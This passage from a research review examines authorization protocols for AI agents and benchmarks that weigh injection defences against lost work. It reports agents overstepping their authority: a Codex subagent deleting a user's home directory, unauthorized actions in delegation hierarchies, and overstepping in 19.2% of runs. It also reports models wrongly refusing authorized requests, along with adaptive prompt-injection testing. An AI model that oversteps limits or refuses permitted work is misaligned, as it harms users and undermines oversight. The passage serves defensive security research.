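MCP launched in November 2024 without requiring authentication for remote servers, and later versions added OAuth and stricter checks. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that MCP's software development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as often as at the start of the year.

The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), dated 28 July 2026, now discourages dynamic client registration and keeps it only for older systems. Programs should instead identify themselves with a web address where the authorization server can look up their details. But authorization remains optional, so a server with no authentication can still comply with the protocol.

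The specification also describes how an agent can gain permissions during a task. If a token is too narrow for a request, the server should refuse it and list the scopes that the operation needs. The program can then ask for a new token. If $S$ is the set of scopes it has already requested and $N$ the set it needs now, it asks for

$$S' = S \cup N.$$

Keeping the earlier scopes prevents the program from losing access it needs for other operations. But if the assistant opens the returns ledger once, its later requests will also include the ledger, even if it no longer needs that access. Permissions therefore accumulate unless the authorization server refuses the request or the user, if asked, declines to consent.

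A2A has a comparable feature with fewer rules. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that in version 1.0.0 an agent can pause a task to request authorization. The request passes up the delegation chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how to revoke it. AGNTCY, which offers identity software for agents, argues that filling this gap requires verifiable agent identities and permissions tied to the task.

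Developers can add such limits without replacing the protocol. Wei and Xiong describe an extension called cA2A, which adds credentials whose permissions can only narrow as agents pass them on. Its developers tested the narrowing on 5,400 generated delegation chains, and verifying a chain took about 0.22 milliseconds per handover. Wei and Xiong conclude that the cryptography already exists, but that there is no shared vocabulary for the permissions it narrows.

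NIST has not yet settled on guidance for agents. In February 2026, NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* asked which standards need to change, whether an agent's identity should last only as long as its task, and how to issue and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's announcement of a conference session on a planned demonstration project. NIST's page for the project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on what the project should cover and whether a demonstration is the best way to help.

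## What the tests show about protection and lost work

Tests of stricter authorization need to count lost work as well as successful attacks, but researchers have not agreed on criteria for these tests, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out. The paper recommends also measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users.

### The cost of the Agentic Principal Chain

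Muruaga measured lost work for the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), which refuses forbidden combinations of actions across a whole session. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 949 AgentDojo pairs, each combining a user's task with an attacker's goal, three times in each setting. Under strict rules, APC refused every action that needed a person's approval, and utility fell by 13.9 percentage points. In a second setting, a simulated person approved every action that lacked only approval, and utility fell by 8.6 points.

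| Domain | Pairs | Without APC | Strict rules | Simulated approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 560 | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking | 144 | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel | 140 | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack | 105 | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |

The overall figures mostly reflect office work, which supplies well over half of the pairs. Banking lost the most under strict rules, more than a quarter of the tasks the agent otherwise completed. Approvals recovered about half of that loss. In Slack, they recovered only 3.5 of the 16.5 points lost, so other rules must have caused most of the loss, although results there also varied a lot between runs.

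A company adopting APC might lose more work than this at first. Before the final runs, Muruaga corrected rules that were unworkable in these four domains, and a company with its own tools would have to find such mistakes itself. The simulated approver also took no time and never refused a legitimate request.

### A matched comparison with Progent

Muruaga also ran Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy for the task, with the same model and handwritten policies. He observed no successful attacks against either system. In banking, the agent completed 59.7% of tasks with Progent and 58.8% with APC. In the workspace domain, it completed 88.5% with Progent and 86.7% with APC. Weighted by the number of pairs, the difference is 1.6 points in Progent's favour. Muruaga had decided beforehand to treat results within two points of each other as equivalent.

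The banking gap is smaller than the variation between runs, but the workspace gap is larger, so Progent may have a slight real advantage in the workspace domain. The utility comparison covers only those two domains and uses a version of Progent that predates its solver for detecting expansions. It also doesn't cover model-written policies, which may block more work than expert-written ones. No attack succeeded against either system, so the test cannot show which one protects better.

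### Figures from different tests

The other systems' results come from tests that differ in almost every respect:

| System | Year | Test and model | Measure | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAgent | 2026 | API-Bank, one agent | Correct tool calls | 72.97% | 68.29% |
| CaMeL | 2026 | AgentDojo banking, run by Garby and colleagues | Tasks completed | Policy checks off | Half as many with checks on |
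| CSAgent | 2025 | AgentDojo under attack, DeepSeek-V3 | Tasks completed | 53.75% | 35.48% |
| MiniScope | 2025 | Generated requests for ten applications | Running time | | 1% to 6% longer |

The MiniScope figure measures delay, so it can't be compared with the others. CSAgent's loss of 18 points is larger than APC's, but Gong and colleagues ended each task as soon as one check failed, when a real agent could have tried another route or asked the user. They also treated email and web pages as untrusted, which blocked many tasks that depended on them. In Slack, completion fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. Their headline figure, an average decrease of 9.33% over three benchmarks, is much lower because the other two benchmarks lost less than 5%.

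In the travel domain, CSAgent raised completion from 27.14% to 32.14%, probably because an unprotected agent that obeys an attacker often fails the user's task as well. A defence can save some tasks by stopping attacks and lose others by blocking legitimate actions, and utility under attack combines both effects. Shi and colleagues help separate these effects by reporting Progent's utility both with and without an attack.

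SEAgent's average also combines very different results. With its memory component on, correctness fell from 74.39% to 50.00% on two-tool tasks but rose from 66.67% to 77.78% on tasks with three or more tools. In a separate test with several agents, Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent raised the success rate from 52.46% to 63.11% on mortgage tasks and from 71.97% to 74.24% on travel tasks. They had switched off the security rules, so the gain probably comes from how SEAgent manages memory. The test therefore doesn't measure how much the rules would reduce success when agents delegate.

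*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. This needn't contradict the loss in the table, which is the effect of the policy checks in one domain. CaMeL also depends on tool documentation, because it plans before it sees any tool output. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add each tool's output format to its description before CaMeL or multi-CaMeL achieved reasonable utility.

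Security figures have the same problem. When Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent on InjecAgent, no attacks succeeded. Muruaga tested a simplified imitation of SEAgent and assumed, as in his APC test, that the model always obeyed the attacker, and 29.5% of the attacks succeeded. The imitation was weaker than SEAgent because it tracked only how sensitive the data were, and Muruaga's test was also harder. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) avoids such mismatches by testing every kind of defence against the same attacker and with the same check of what actually happened. But it uses simple versions of each defence, so its results would not rank the published systems either.

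### Authorized work that models refuse

Some lost work has nothing to do with enforcement. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 135 pairs of nearly identical situations. In one pair, a memo asks the agent to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The memo comes from a verified employee in the first version and an unverified outsider in the second. The model passes only if it sends the list in the first version and not in the second, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

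Without information to distinguish the two versions, the models passed 5.8% of the pairs. When software labelled each document's author and listed the session's permissions, they passed 49%. Adding a perfect check that blocked every unauthorized action raised this only to 63%, because the models still failed 37% of the authorized requests. When they gave a reason, they most often said the resource was sensitive, although the permissions covered it.

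The models failed authorized requests at about the same rate with or without the labels and permission lists. A tester who compared a protected agent with a perfect score would therefore blame the rules for refusals that the model would have made anyway. The protected agent has to be compared with the same model running without the rules, as in Muruaga's test.

### Longer delegation chains

AgentDojo and InjecAgent each test one agent at a time. Muruaga ran APC on 99 scripted chains of two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. These runs test the enforcement software, not whether agents can finish their work.

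*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests delegation with real models. It describes a case from July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. The benchmark has 600 office tasks with no attacker. In each task, the agents must prepare something, such as a batch of payments, but the final step requires the user's approval.

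On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks, while hierarchies in which supervisors delegate to workers did so in 11.7%. The rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervisors to 19.8% with three, while task completion rose by only 4.6 percentage points. Deeper hierarchies also had more agents and made more tool calls, so depth alone may not explain the increase. When the user's restriction was lost or weakened, it happened at the first handover in more than 70% of cases.

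Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. The first derives a policy from the user's original request, stores it outside the agents and checks every call against it. The second narrows the policy as agents pass it down the chain. The second defence prevented every unauthorized action, but it blocked up to 54.5% of the calls the tasks required and reduced task completion by up to 36.3 points. The first let some unauthorized actions through, partly because the test approved every confirmation request automatically, but it changed task completion by at most 4.5 points.

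The delegating agents could not foresee what later work would need, so they narrowed the policy too far. This is good evidence against letting a model decide how much to narrow a grant. It is weaker evidence about designs such as Red Hat's, where people define each agent's role in advance.

### Grants that change and agents that act at once

Most benchmarks fix the permissions when a task begins. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when somebody withdraws a grant. In each pair of cases, the agent has the same access at first, but in one case a second grant also supports that access, like the legal department's grant to the reviewing agent. When somebody withdraws the first grant, the agent should keep its access only if it has the second.

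A record of who has access now isn't enough to tell these cases apart. Choi and colleagues prove that for $N$ agents and $r$ permissions, an exact record needs memory proportional to $rN$ if nobody can revoke a grant. With unrestricted revocation, this grows to $rN^2$, because the system has to store who granted what to whom.

In one test, four open-weight models received short extracts from the history of grants and got both cases right in at most 2 of 16 pairs. When trusted software also supplied the current decision, they got 15 or 16 right. This improvement is unsurprising because the decision gave them the answer, but it suggests that agents should ask such software instead of reconstructing their permissions from a summary.

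Tests can also miss failures that occur when agents act at the same time, because an ordinary successful run may contain no timeouts or competing requests. Zhou and Zhang propose test environments that introduce these deliberately, for example by having several agents retry a purchase while somebody revokes the grant. APC's guarantee assumes that the software checks actions one at a time, and a single-agent benchmark cannot show whether an implementation does so.

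### Attackers who adapt

AgentDojo comes with fixed attack texts, and newer models may already resist them. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), two current models resisted all 20 attacks in a banking test without any defence. Adding a strict list of allowed payments reduced the share of tasks they completed when not under attack from 100% to 80%, because it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient. The list also blocked several calls aimed at the attacker's goal, but those attacks would have failed anyway, so in this test the defence only reduced the work completed.

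The defence can still be useful, because real attackers can change their text. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite the attacks and tests ten defences with five target models. Many defences failed far more often than fixed attacks had suggested, but some remained effective, especially ones that restrict the system around the model. Muruaga also cites a contest in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models tested, at rates of 0.5% to 8.5%. His own adaptive attacks on APC are weaker evidence than an independent team's would be.

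Tests built around attackers also miss agents that overstep without being attacked. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) tested four models on 286 tasks in several configurations, and the models exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Ordinary pressures in the task caused more overstepping than planted instructions did. Agents overstepped at similar rates whether or not the overstepping caused direct harm, so a test that checks only for harm would miss many violations.

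### What an agent did and what it could have done

Suppose a company tests the office assistant 100 times and finds no violations, because the assistant sends the report only to Alice each time. With a "send mail" token, the assistant could still have sent the report to Bob in any of those runs. A newer model or a successful attacker could later use the same token differently.

Two checks express Zhou and Zhang's distinction between what an agent did and what it could still do. Let $O$ be the effects that occurred during the test and $\mathcal{E}$ all the effects that the credentials and enforcement rules would allow. As before, $\alpha$ describes effects in the policy's terms and $[\![P]\!]$ contains the effects that policy $P$ permits. The two checks are

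$$\alpha(O) \subseteq [\![P]\!] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \alpha(\mathcal{E}) \subseteq [\![P]\!].$$

Since $O \subseteq \mathcal{E}$, a system that passes the second check also passes the first, but the reverse doesn't follow. The assistant passes the first check because it never wrote to Bob, but it fails the second because it could have written to him.

MasDrift shows that the first check can be misleading. When GPT-5.6 Sol filled every role in a team, the user's restriction was lost or weakened in 44.7% of runs, yet the agents rarely took an unauthorized action. Xu and colleagues then kept Sol as the lead agent and used the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano for the workers. In hierarchical teams, the share of tasks with an unauthorized action rose from 1.0% to 24.9%. The tools for those actions were available in both setups, and only the Sol workers' restraint had prevented their use.

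One way to test an agent's remaining authority is to remove the model. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) runs the agent on seL4, an operating-system kernel that gives it access only to the functions a task needs, and then replaces the agent with a script that acts as an attacker in full control. The result doesn't depend on whether a particular model would have obeyed the attacker.

Surplus in the remaining authority is harder to measure, because a task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* finds no such set for 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks using Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's services, and for 3.2% of tasks using Google's services. The alternative sets for these tasks always permit different operations. Scoring the sets by severity isn't a reliable way to choose between them, since Microsoft's own scale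 gives the same level to a grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where programs send requests) and one that reaches 355.

Surplus access also changes during a task. For example, the assistant can still read the records after it has finished the draft. *CreepScope* therefore measures the access an agent still has after using it. A test that compares permissions with the whole task would count that access as justified.
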